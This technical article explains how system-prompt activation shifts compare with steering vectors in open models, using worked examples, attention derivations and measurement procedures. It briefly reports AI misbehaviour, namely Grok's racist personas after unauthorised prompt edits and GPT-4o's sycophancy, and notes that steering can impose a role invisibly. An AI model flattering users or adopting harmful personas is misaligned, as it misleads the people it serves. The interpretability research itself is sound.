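# Comparing the activation shifts that prompts cause with steering vectors: cosines, projections and layer profiles

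## Hidden states, prompt shifts and steering vectors

A common way to change how a large language model behaves without retraining it is to put an instruction in its input, such as to answer as a lawyer or to agree with the user. Another is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally while it produces text. Both methods change the same internal numbers, so it makes sense to ask whether they change them in the same way. Each change is a vector, so we can compare the two by the angle between them, their lengths, and where in the model they occur.

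Comparing prompt shifts with steering vectors requires access to a model's activations, which people have when they run open-weight models but not when they use a hosted service. Most of the measurements therefore come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results may not hold in larger ones.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens in Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, average a little under four characters in English. A model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes the vector through a stack of layers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses vectors with 4,096 entries and has 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

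Each layer has two parts. The attention part collects information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each token by itself. Neither replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, an update that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + f_{\ell,t}$$

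where $\ell$ numbers the layers, $t$ the tokens, and $a$ and $f$ are the outputs of attention and feed-forward. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream: the embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The vector $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. Many papers call it an activation. A conversation of 200 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 × 200 = 6,400 hidden states, each with 4,096 entries. From the hidden state after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a change made to a hidden state further down can alter what the model writes.

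Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. An instruction at the start of a text can therefore reach later tokens only through attention, and it can do so again at every layer.

### System prompts and the shift they cause

A system prompt is an instruction from a model's developer or deployer. It applies throughout the conversation and takes precedence over what the user types. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, give the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content, under which the model should refuse a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi. A role instruction, usually part of the system prompt, assigns the model an occupation, character or attitude. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, cite an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which more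 than 90% contained instructions about role or identity.

These texts can have large effects. Neumann and colleagues recount that in July 2025 the chatbot Grok adopted racist personas, which its developer xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. OpenAI edited a system prompt to reduce sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in GPT-4o. But nobody can tell from a prompt's wording alone how it will change the model's answers. That depends on what the model computes from the prompt, which is a reason to look at the hidden states.

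To do so, take a fixed piece of text, say a question and an answer, and run the model over it twice, once with the system prompt in front and once without. The prompt shift of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is the difference:

$$s_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t}^{\text{with prompt}} - h_{\ell,t}^{\text{without prompt}}$$

The index $t$ identifies a token rather than its position, because the system prompt shifts the position of every later token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) defines the effect of a prompt this way, using the tokens of an answer that the model wrote under the instruction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also subtract activations, but they match only the question. The model answers it separately under the role prompt and under its default prompt, so the two answers can differ in wording.

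Because hidden states are sums, a shift is a sum too. In a model such as Llama, the embedding depends only on the token, so it cancels in the subtraction. The shift is therefore the total change that the prompt causes in what layers 1 to $\ell$ add.

### Steering vectors and difference in means

A steering vector $v_\ell$ is a direction that someone adds to the hidden states at layer $\ell$ in order to change behaviour:

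$$h_{\ell,t}' = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v_\ell$ has a layer index but no token index. The simplest and most common form of steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token it steers, whereas a prompt shift can differ from token to token.

The vector has to come from somewhere, and researchers usually get it by contrast. Activation Addition, one of the methods that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises, takes a single pair of contrasting prompts, records the hidden states at one layer and subtracts them. Contrastive Activation Addition does the same with many examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it as a difference in means:

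$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $D_+$ is a set of examples that show the trait, $D_-$ is a contrasting set, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of example $x$. Other versions use the hidden state at other tokens or average over several. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the choice of sets, the token positions and any rescaling determine the resulting direction.

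So a model has no single "sycophancy vector". The vector can depend even on how it is calculated from the two groups being contrasted. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares difference in means with vectors taken from a logistic regression, a classifier that separates the two groups. The two methods gave nearly the same direction for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model, and for honesty in the Llama model, with average cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions). For honesty in the Qwen model, the average cosine was 0.80.

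### Cosine and projection on an example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two entries. Two flattering answers give (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two plain answers give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The flattering mean is (4, 5) and the plain mean is (1, 1), so the difference in means is $v$ = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. A system prompt that asks for flattery moves the hidden state of one token from (1, 2) to (6, 2). The prompt shift is $s$ = (5, 0), which also has length 5.

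The cosine is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(s, v) = \frac{s \cdot v}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{5\times 3 + 0\times 4}{5 \times 5} = 0.6$$

The cosine measures direction only. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. The projection of $s$ on $v$ is the signed length of $s$ along the direction of $v$, here 15 / 5 = 3. Subtracting the part of the shift that lies along $v$, which is (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4), a vector of length 4 at a right angle to $v$. Even with a cosine of 0.6, this prompt therefore moved the hidden state further off the line of $v$ than along it.

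A few other shifts, compared with the same $v$, show how the two measures come apart:

| Prompt shift | Length | Cosine with (3, 4) | Projection on (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | −5 |

Doubling a shift doubles its projection and leaves the cosine alone. The tiny shift (0.3, 0.4) has a perfect cosine and hardly moves anything.

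The same four answers also show how an average can hide disagreement among examples. Pairing (5, 4) with (2, 0) and (3, 6) with (0, 2) makes both differences exactly (3, 4). Swapping the partners changes the differences to (5, 2) and (1, 6), whose cosines with $v$ are about 0.85 and 0.89, but leaves $v$ unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the mean cosine between such differences and the steering vector to gauge how well one direction represents them all, and notes that the pairing affects this mean but not the vector.

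### The question, and what hangs on it

Does a prompt move hidden states along the direction of a separately extracted steering vector? The vector must be extracted separately because one computed from the prompt's own shifts would align with them by construction. The question has three parts, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

- Direction. Do $s$ and $v$ point the same way? The cosine answers this.
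- Size. Does the prompt move hidden states as far along $v$ as steering does at a useful strength? This takes the projection, compared with $\alpha$ times the length of $v$.
- Place. Does the movement happen at the same tokens and layers? Here there is already a clear mismatch with steering at constant strength. In Llama-3.2-3B, at layer 16, Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts for sycophancy moved some tokens of the answer strongly and barely touched others. They report similar behaviour for other traits and models.

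Whether steering can replace a prompt depends on the answer. A replacement would be useful because users can override a system prompt with their own instructions, and the prompt's effect can weaken within eight rounds of conversation. The results so far are mixed. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues counted an answer as a success if a judge model rated it coherent and fully in role. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a role vector raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, which they could not distinguish from the rate under a role prompt. On questions from the role's own field, however, the prompt succeeded more often (80.0% against 55.6%). In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector raised the success rate by at most 7 percentage points, leaving it about 20 points below the prompt's. Steered roles also faded over 30 turns in Qwen, at a rate they could not distinguish from that of prompted roles.

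A steering vector might also be used to measure a prompt's effect. People who write a system prompt cannot see from the wording what it does to the model, and someone with access to the hidden states can give a model a role by adding a vector, which leaves no trace in the prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a test of such measurements on system prompts that expressed a trait at five graded levels. Scores computed from persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, rose roughly in line with the level. This is encouraging for ranking prompts by one trait, but it does not establish that the vector captures most of what a prompt changes, because a measurement along $v$ leaves out any change at right angles to it. In the two-dimensional example, it would include the 3 and leave out the 4.

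A last, more theoretical question is whether prompting is itself a kind of steering that the model performs on its own hidden states, as Heyman and Vandeputte propose. Exact equivalence looks unlikely. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove, under assumptions they consider practical, that almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal state that steering creates. Their theorem concerns only exact equality, so a prompt could still come close, and finding out how close requires measurement.

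### The order of work

A comparison that can bear any of these conclusions goes through seven steps.

1. Measure the prompt shift on the same tokens with and without the prompt, over enough different texts that the average does not hinge on a few of them.
2. Obtain a steering vector for the same trait from other material.
3. Compare the two by cosine and projection, and by the size of the error left over when the vector stands in for the shift.
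4. Check the cosine against chance and noise. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost perpendicular, but hidden states are far from random, so unrelated vectors can agree more than one would guess. Noise works the other way and lowers the cosine between vectors whose true directions are identical.
5. Repeat at every layer, since a match at one layer may be absent at the next.
6. Test whether the shifts from different texts and tokens lie along one direction or spread over several. If they spread, no single vector can match them all.
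7. Test behaviour. Add the vector and see whether the model does what it does under the prompt.

Skipping the last step is risky even when the cosine is high, as an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows. When steered at layer 12 with a vector derived from fine-tuning, the model followed misleading cues at a rate of 0.87, against 0.18 for a random direction. A second vector, derived from in-context examples, had a cosine of 0.64 with the first vector and produced a rate of 0.53. A third vector, the shift that fine-tuning caused on generic prompts, had a slightly higher cosine of 0.70 with the first but produced a rate of only 0.28.

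## Why a prompt might act like an added vector

A prompt affects later tokens only through attention, and a simple formula describes how extra tokens change attention. The formula shows where a prompt resembles an added vector and where it does not.

### Extra tokens in one attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work side by side. A head computes a query $q$ from the hidden state of the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$ from the hidden state of every token up to and including it. The query and the keys set the weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

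$$o = \frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query. Now put prompt tokens in front of the text, and hold the query and the keys and values of the text tokens fixed. The prompt tokens add terms to both sums. Let $o_P$ be the output the head would give from the prompt tokens alone, and let $a$ be their share of the total weight. Then

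$$o_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,o + a\,o_P, \qquad o_{\text{new}} - o = a\,(o_P - o)$$

The head multiplies its output by a matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream, so it contributes $a\,W_O(o_P - o)$ to the prompt shift.

The size of that contribution depends on $a$, which differs from token to token because each token has its own query. The direction depends on $o_P - o$. If the prompt were a single token, $o_P$ would be constant and equal to that token's value, but with a longer prompt it changes with how each query's attention is spread across the prompt's tokens. The old output $o$ also changes with the text.

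In an invented example, an attention head attends to two text tokens, with values (2, 0) and (0, 2), and two prompt tokens, with values (5, 1) and (1, 5). The table gives the result for three queries.

| Query | Weights on text | Weights on prompt | $a$ | $o$ | $o_P$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
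| C | 1.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | (0.5, 1.5) | (4, 2) | (0.875, 0.125) |

Queries A and B produce shifts in the same direction, one twice as long as the other. Query C gives the prompt the same share as A does, but the cosine between their shifts is only 0.8.

For a prompt to act like a constant steering vector, Heyman and Vandeputte have to assume that the shifts at all tokens lie along one direction and are the same size. The formula gives little reason to expect equal sizes, and the uneven shifts they measured in Llama-3.2-3B contradict that assumption. A single direction is more plausible, at least for a head that takes much the same information from the prompt at every token, but the formula does not determine which direction it is. The shift from a sycophancy prompt will have a high cosine with a sycophancy vector only if the values at the prompt tokens, after multiplication by $W_O$,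 happen to point in that vector's direction.

### From one head to a whole network

In the first layer of a model such as Llama, the formula is exact for every head, because the prompt does not change the embeddings of the text tokens. But even in this layer, the shift is a sum over heads, each with its own share $a$. Suppose one head always pushes along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). A token with shares of 0.4 and 0.1 gets the shift (0.4, 0.1), while a token with the shares reversed gets (0.1, 0.4). The cosine between the two shifts is 0.47, although neither head changed direction. The feed-forward part then adds a change that is generally not proportional to the change in its input.

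From the second layer on, the text tokens arrive with hidden states that the prompt has already altered, so their queries, keys and values are different too. Write $\tilde o$ for what a head would output from the altered text tokens without the prompt tokens. The shift becomes

$$o_{\text{new}} - o = a\,(o_P - \tilde o) + (\tilde o - o)$$

The first term comes directly from the prompt. The second comes from text tokens that earlier layers changed, and it can be large even where $a$ is close to zero. Heyman and Vandeputte similarly distinguish the accumulated prompt shift from layer $\ell$'s local contribution. The formula for a single head is therefore a reason to look for agreement with a steering vector, but it isn't enough to predict a cosine at layer 16.

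### Replacing a prompt token by changing an existing one

The derivation compares a head with and without the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask whether steering can produce the same head output without any prompt. In their basic case the prompt is one token $p$, appended to the input, and steering adds a displacement $r$ to the hidden state of the last input token, $n$. They compare the head's output at a later token, holding all other hidden states fixed. (For a prompt placed in front, they suggest steering the first input token in the same way.)

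Their construction steers token $n$ so that it contributes as much to the head's output as $n$ and the prompt token $p$ would together. This requires raising its weight from $w_n$ to $w_n + w_p$ and changing its value to the weighted average of the values of $n$ and $p$. In the invented head above, suppose $n$ is the second text token, with weight 3 and value (0, 2), and $p$ is the first prompt token, with weight 1 and value (5, 1). The steered token must then have weight 4 and value (1.25, 1.75). The head outputs (1.57, 1) whether we add only $p$ or steer $n$ in this way.

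The displacement that achieves this is

$$r = \frac{w_p}{w_n + w_p}\,(h_p - h_n) + c\,z$$

The first term corrects the value by moving the hidden state part of the way towards that of the prompt token. The second adjusts the weight by adding $c$ times $z$, a direction that changes the attention score but that the head's value matrix maps to zero. The theorem requires that such a $z$ exists. This is a mild condition, since a head's values usually have far fewer entries than a hidden state, so many directions do not affect them.

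Zhu and Zhu built $r$ for one query, but a useful steering vector has to work for many. They show that the same $r$ still gives an exact match when the query changes, as long as the change is perpendicular to both $\Delta k$ and $W_K r$, where $\Delta k$ is the difference between the keys of $p$ and $n$, and $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys. The first condition keeps the ratio of weights between $p$ and $n$ constant, and the second keeps the effect of steering on the weight of $n$ constant. If queries have 128 entries, the query can change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. The remaining directions matter a great deal, because movement along $\Delta k$ is what makes one token give more weight to the prompt than another does.

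Outside the matching set, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance $\rho$ from it:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}} - o_{\text{prompt}} \rVert \le \min\left\{D,\; \frac{D\,(2\lVert \Delta k\rVert + \lVert W_K r\rVert)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\;\rho\right\}$$

$D$ is the largest distance between any two of the original values, so the error must be small when a head's tokens all have similar values.

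With several prompt tokens or several steered tokens, a matching displacement still exists for any one query, under the same condition. But the theorem now guarantees that the match holds as the query changes only if all the relative weights among these tokens stay constant. Each additional token, whether prompt or steered, can add another direction in which the query must not change, so steering more positions does not help. For a prompt of 20 tokens and one steered token, there can be 21 such directions. Once the prompt tokens' keys differ in as many independent directions as a query has entries, the guarantee covers only the original query. Most system prompts are long enough for this to matter.

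Zhu and Zhu tested this picture on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They first counted the dimensions of harmless change and found fewer as they added prompt or steered tokens, which nearly follows from the algebra. Their second experiment is more informative because it uses the model's real attention computation, including the normalisation and position encoding omitted from the theory. Using four prompt tokens, and steering one input token and three generated ones, they fitted a displacement that approximately matched the prompted output at a reference query. They then perturbed the query, either in random directions or in directions that are harmful according to the theory. The error was very small at zero distance from the matching set and rose with distance. In a third experiment, the error tended to increase both when they lengthened the prompt while steering only the last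 input token and when they steered more tokens against a single prompt token.

These results support the geometry near one query. They don't show how far the queries in an ordinary answer stray from the matching set, because the second experiment used artificial perturbations. A match in each head also doesn't guarantee a match for the layer. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads in which each head has a displacement that works for it alone, but no single displacement works for both. In other cases, errors from different heads can cancel when the model adds their outputs. The theorems also cover only one layer, because steering there changes the states that later layers receive.

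The theorems do not guarantee a high cosine between $r$ and the prompt shift or a steering vector. The displacement $r$ is at a token that the head attends to, while the effect it reproduces appears at a later token, so $r$ need not resemble the prompt shift at either token. Nor is $r$ unique. Adding a vector that the value matrix maps to zero and that leaves the score unchanged can change the cosine of $r$ with a given steering vector without changing this head's output at that query. The outputs can therefore match exactly even when the directions match poorly. Zhu and Zhu did find positive cosines between a difference in means and a displacement fitted across all heads of OLMo 3 7B, but the theorems do not imply this empirical result.

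### The prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the same change in the attention output and express its effect as a change in the model's weights. Let $y$ be the output of the attention part for some token without the prompt, and $y + \delta$ the output with it. The feed-forward part begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. They look for a matrix $\Delta W$ that gives the same product without the prompt:

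$$(W + \Delta W)\,y = W(y + \delta), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,y^{\top}}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $y$ gives $W\delta$, as required. Of the many matrices that would do this, $\Delta W$ has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has rank one, so its product with any vector lies along the single direction $W\delta$. The result assumes only that $y$ is not zero, so it holds for any kind of attention and for other layers that combine a token with its context.

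The attention output also goes straight into the residual stream, so Dherin and colleagues add a second correction, equal to $\delta$ itself, to the constant term at the end of the layer. Adding a constant there is effectively activation steering. In this sense, a prompt acts as an added vector at every layer, together with a change of weights.

But both corrections depend on the token. Dherin and colleagues say that one fixed update cannot in general represent a context exactly. Finding a rank-one update at each token also doesn't show that the shifts of different tokens share a direction, because any change to a single nonzero vector can be written as a rank-one matrix acting on it.

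They also fitted a single matrix to approximate the updates for many queries at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they computed the matrix from between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. With more queries, the output came closer to that of the model with the real context, including on the unseen queries. This is some evidence that a compact replacement for a context can work, though a fixed matrix can shift different inputs in different directions, while a steering vector shifts them all in the same direction.

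All of their experiments use small transformers trained on linear regression. In a ten-layer transformer, the patched and prompted outputs agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about language. Two later papers build on the theorem. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) combines the updates for individual tokens into token-independent patches, and uses them to explain both steering vectors and direct edits to weight matrices. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also uses a transformer trained on linear regression, this one with five layers, and leaves models trained on language to future work. The theory does not predict the cosine between a token's $\delta$ and a separately extracted steering vector.

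### Evidence and prior belief

The account of Bigelow and colleagues starts from behaviour. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist", and apply Bayes' rule. Steering changes the prior, the belief before any evidence. Examples in the context supply the evidence. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the concept divided by the probability of its opposite, the two effects simply add:

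$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \kappa\, m + \gamma\, N^{1-\beta}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the strength of steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ convert strength and examples into log-odds, and the exponent makes each further example add less than the one before.

Adding to the log-odds can change the probability abruptly. If the log-odds start at −4, the model shows the behaviour about 2% of the time. Steering that adds 2 raises this to 12%, as do examples in the prompt that add 2. Using both raises it to 50%.

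Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement. The researchers gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in character, and steered it with a difference-in-means vector. When fitted to some of the steering strengths, the equation predicted the probabilities at the rest with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model needed to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. These fits are impressive, but they describe average behaviour on yes-or-no questions and hold only within a limited range of steering strengths. The contexts were series of examples, so the results don't establish that the equation applies to a one-sentence instruction.

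To connect steering with belief, they assume that the log-odds rise linearly as a hidden state moves along the concept's direction. If the context works through the same direction, the shift caused by a prompt that makes the persona more likely should have a positive projection on that direction at the layer where the model represents the belief. The cosine could still be small, because the prompt may also move the hidden state far in directions that do not affect the answer. The fit cannot confirm even the positive projection, because it uses answer probabilities, and two interventions can have additive effects on an answer without sharing a direction inside the model.

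After scaling all vectors to the same length, Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors extracted from contexts with several examples had a weaker steering effect than vectors from a single question. This doesn't fit well with a shared direction, because if examples move the hidden state along the concept's direction, the vectors from several examples should steer at least as well. Bigelow and colleagues can't yet explain the result.

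## Measuring the shift that a prompt causes

A prompt shift is the difference in a model's activations between two runs, so it includes the effect of everything that differs between them. Besides the prompt, that can include the wording of the answer, the length of the input, or a line of text that software added automatically. It is good practice to remove these other differences where possible and record the rest.

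### The procedure

1. Choose questions that leave room for the behaviour. A sycophancy prompt can change little in the answer to a sum, but a lot when a user states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees.
2. Have the model answer each question under the prompt, and save the answers.
3. Run the model over each question and saved answer twice, with and without the prompt, and record the hidden states after every layer.
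4. Align the tokens. Everything after the prompt is the same in both runs, so count backwards from the end and pair last token with last token. Check that the token numbers match, because a tokeniser can split text differently where the prompt joins it.
5. Subtract each hidden state in the run without the prompt from its partner.
6. Average over the tokens of each answer, then over answers:

$$\bar s_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\frac{1}{T_q}\sum_{t=1}^{T_q} s_{\ell,t}(q)$$

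Here $Q$ is the set of answers and $T_q$ is the number of tokens in answer $q$. Averaging within each answer first gives every answer the same weight. If we pooled all tokens instead, an answer of 400 tokens would count eight times as much as one of 50. Keeping the individual shifts as well is useful because the average does not show how much they vary.

For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte combined 20 questions with five wordings of the prompt and sampled ten answers to each combination, 1,000 in all. They discarded answers that a judge model found incoherent or lacking in the trait, so an average over the rest describes what the prompt does when it works. That suits a comparison with steering, but anyone who filters this way should report how many answers they dropped, because the prompt's typical effect may be smaller.

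### Why both runs need the same answer

Step 3 uses teacher forcing in both runs. We give the model a fixed text and record its hidden states as it processes that text. In free generation, the model would instead add each token it generates to its own input.

Suppose we let the model write its own answer in each run. Call the answer it gives with the prompt $y_P$ and the one without it $y_0$, and let $h(\cdot,\cdot)$ be the hidden state averaged over an answer's tokens, with $P$ for the prompt and $\varnothing$ for no prompt. The difference then splits into two parts:

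$$h(P, y_P) - h(\varnothing, y_0) = \underbrace{h(P, y_P) - h(\varnothing, y_P)}_{\text{effect of the prompt}} + \underbrace{h(\varnothing, y_P) - h(\varnothing, y_0)}_{\text{effect of different words}}$$

When a prompt changes the words of an answer, the effect of the different words can inflate the shift's cosine with a steering vector. In an invented example with two entries, the average hidden state is (1, 1) for a plain answer without the prompt, (4, 1) for a flattering answer without the prompt, and (6, 3) for the same flattering answer with it. If the model answers freely, giving the plain answer without the prompt and the flattering one with it, the difference is (5, 2), which has a cosine of 0.93 with a steering vector along (1, 0). With the flattering answer held fixed, the prompt shift is (2, 2) and its cosine is only 0.71. This inflation is a real risk because a steering vector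 extracted from flattering and plain texts is likely to lie close to the effect of different words. The role shifts of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, who matched only the question, include that effect.

We still have to decide which answer to feed to both runs. Heyman and Vandeputte use the answer that the model wrote with the prompt. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent social roles, uses the answer that the model wrote without a role.

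Measuring the shift on a flattering answer may underestimate it, especially late in a long answer. The text already contains evidence of flattery, so the hidden states without the prompt may also move in that direction, and the subtraction removes the effect that text and prompt share. With a plain answer, the prompted model processes text that doesn't follow its instructions, and the shift may include an effect of this mismatch. The flattering answer seems the better default because it resembles the text a steered model should produce. Repeating the measurement on the plain answer shows how much the result depends on this choice.

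### What to compare the prompt with

"Without the prompt" can mean several things, and each leaves something different in the shift.

| Comparison run | What else stays in the difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Extra length, the markers around a system message, the effect of having any instruction at all | What does adding this prompt do? |
| The model's default system prompt | The loss of the default text, including any line about the model's identity | What does replacing the default do? |
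| A neutral prompt of equal length | The neutral prompt's own content, with a minus sign | What does this prompt do that another of the same size does not? |

In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study groups of AI agents that develop software together, each with a role such as chief executive. For each role, they record the hidden state at the last token of a task with and without the role instruction, and average the difference over many tasks. Averaging reduces effects peculiar to one task, but it can't remove anything the instruction adds every time, such as the effect of its length. In their notation the instruction follows the task, so unless the input ends with the same markers in both runs, the subtraction compares hidden states at two different tokens.

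A run that seems to have no system prompt may have one anyway. Chat models receive their input through a chat template, a piece of code that arranges the system prompt, the question and the answer into one sequence of tokens. Some templates insert a default when the user supplies no system prompt. The template distributed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, adds a line that introduces the model as Qwen and as a helpful assistant. A sycophancy prompt then replaces this line. Writing $D$ for the default, we get

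$$h^{P} - h^{D} = (h^{P} - h^{\varnothing}) - (h^{D} - h^{\varnothing})$$

The measured shift is the effect of the sycophancy prompt minus the effect of the identity line. Comparing other prompts with the same default subtracts the identity line's effect from their shifts too, which can make unrelated prompts look more alike than they should.

Printing the full token sequence of both runs before recording anything will catch this. To measure the effect of the instruction alone, one can keep the default line in both runs and append the instruction to it in only one of them. The default line is a good comparison for a developer who plans to replace it, provided they know it is there.

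Length matters even if the extra text is irrelevant. The attention formula for a single head implies that any token placed before the text takes some of the attention weight and so changes the head's output. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for steering vectors in *AutoLexSteer*. The prompts on the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing, and the resulting direction may encode those differences instead of the intended concept. They contrast lists of clues to two related words, such as "bank" and "treasury", and discard any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

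A neutral prompt with the same number of tokens and the same layout cancels much of this. But no prompt is entirely neutral. "Answer the question in your usual way" is still an instruction, and random words might make the model treat its input as damaged. Averaging over several neutral prompts makes the result depend less on any one of them. It also helps to measure the shift from no prompt to each neutral prompt. The length of that shift shows how far a prompt moves the hidden states just by being there, and measuring it takes one more run per text and neutral prompt.

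Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Where Steering Signals Come From* on which subtraction gives useful vectors. They gave models an instruction, three worked examples, a question and the start of an answer, such as "I feel less stressed with my". They recorded the hidden state just before the target word, which in this example is "dog". They then built steering vectors from these states in three ways and measured how often steering succeeded. The table gives the success rates when they averaged over source prompts.

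| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting a contrasting prompt | Subtracting the same question and start of an answer, without the instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The last column is a prompt shift at one token, and it does best in every model. This is mainly evidence for holding the text fixed. It doesn't prove that a comparison with no prompt is better than one with a neutral prompt, because the contrasting prompts differed in their final words as well as their instructions.

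The same experiment shows why we should subtract the hidden state without the prompt. The hidden states with and without the instruction and examples had an average cosine of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. So, especially in Gemma and Qwen, the hidden state under a prompt depends a lot on the question and the words just before it, which are present either way.

### Accumulated and local shifts

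Heyman and Vandeputte define two kinds of prompt shift at layer $\ell$, which differ in their baseline. The accumulated shift is the $s_{\ell,t}$ used so far, and its baseline is a complete run without the prompt.

The local shift isolates the effect that the prompt tokens have within layer $\ell$. Its baseline is the output of layer $\ell$ when the text tokens keep their hidden states from the prompted run after layer $\ell-1$, but the prompt tokens' hidden states are replaced by those from an unprompted run. When the prompt is placed before the text, the unprompted run has no corresponding tokens, so the layer in effect runs on the text tokens alone.

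Local shifts do not add up to the accumulated shift. Let $F_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ does to the text tokens when it has no access to the prompt. Then

$$s_\ell^{\text{acc}} = s_\ell^{\text{loc}} + \left[F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}^{\text{with prompt}}\big) - F_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}^{\text{without prompt}}\big)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the shift from earlier layers, carried forward and altered by the layer. Suppose, in one dimension, that the prompt adds a shift of 2 at layer 1. At layer 2 the prompt adds another 0.5, and the layer adds 1 because its input has already moved by 2. The local shifts are 2 and 0.5, while the accumulated shift after layer 2 is 3.5.

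The accumulated shift shows how the prompt has changed the hidden state by a given layer. It is the right comparison for a steering vector added at a single layer, and for a difference in means, which also comes from hidden states that include the effects of all earlier layers. The local shift shows at which layers the model uses the prompt, and it is the natural comparison for methods that steer at every layer. The two shifts can differ considerably at the same layer. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte found layers where the local shift was almost zero except at the first few question tokens.

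### Uneven shifts within an answer

Heyman and Vandeputte, who reported the uneven shifts in Llama-3.2-3B discussed earlier, also examine in an appendix which tokens a sycophancy prompt shifts most. They plot the length of the shift at layer 16 for each token in two answers, one to a user who thinks traditional holidays have become too commercial and one to a user who believes AI will replace most jobs. The large shifts occur at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the answer could turn towards sycophancy or away from it. In the answer about holidays, a branching point would be just before the model commits to agreeing with the user.

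This pattern would make sense if the model uses its instructions mainly when it has a choice to make, but two answers are limited evidence, and the appendix describes the pattern without counting how often it occurs. The plots also show only the length of each shift, so a large shift at the end of a sentence could point along a sycophancy vector or at a right angle to it.

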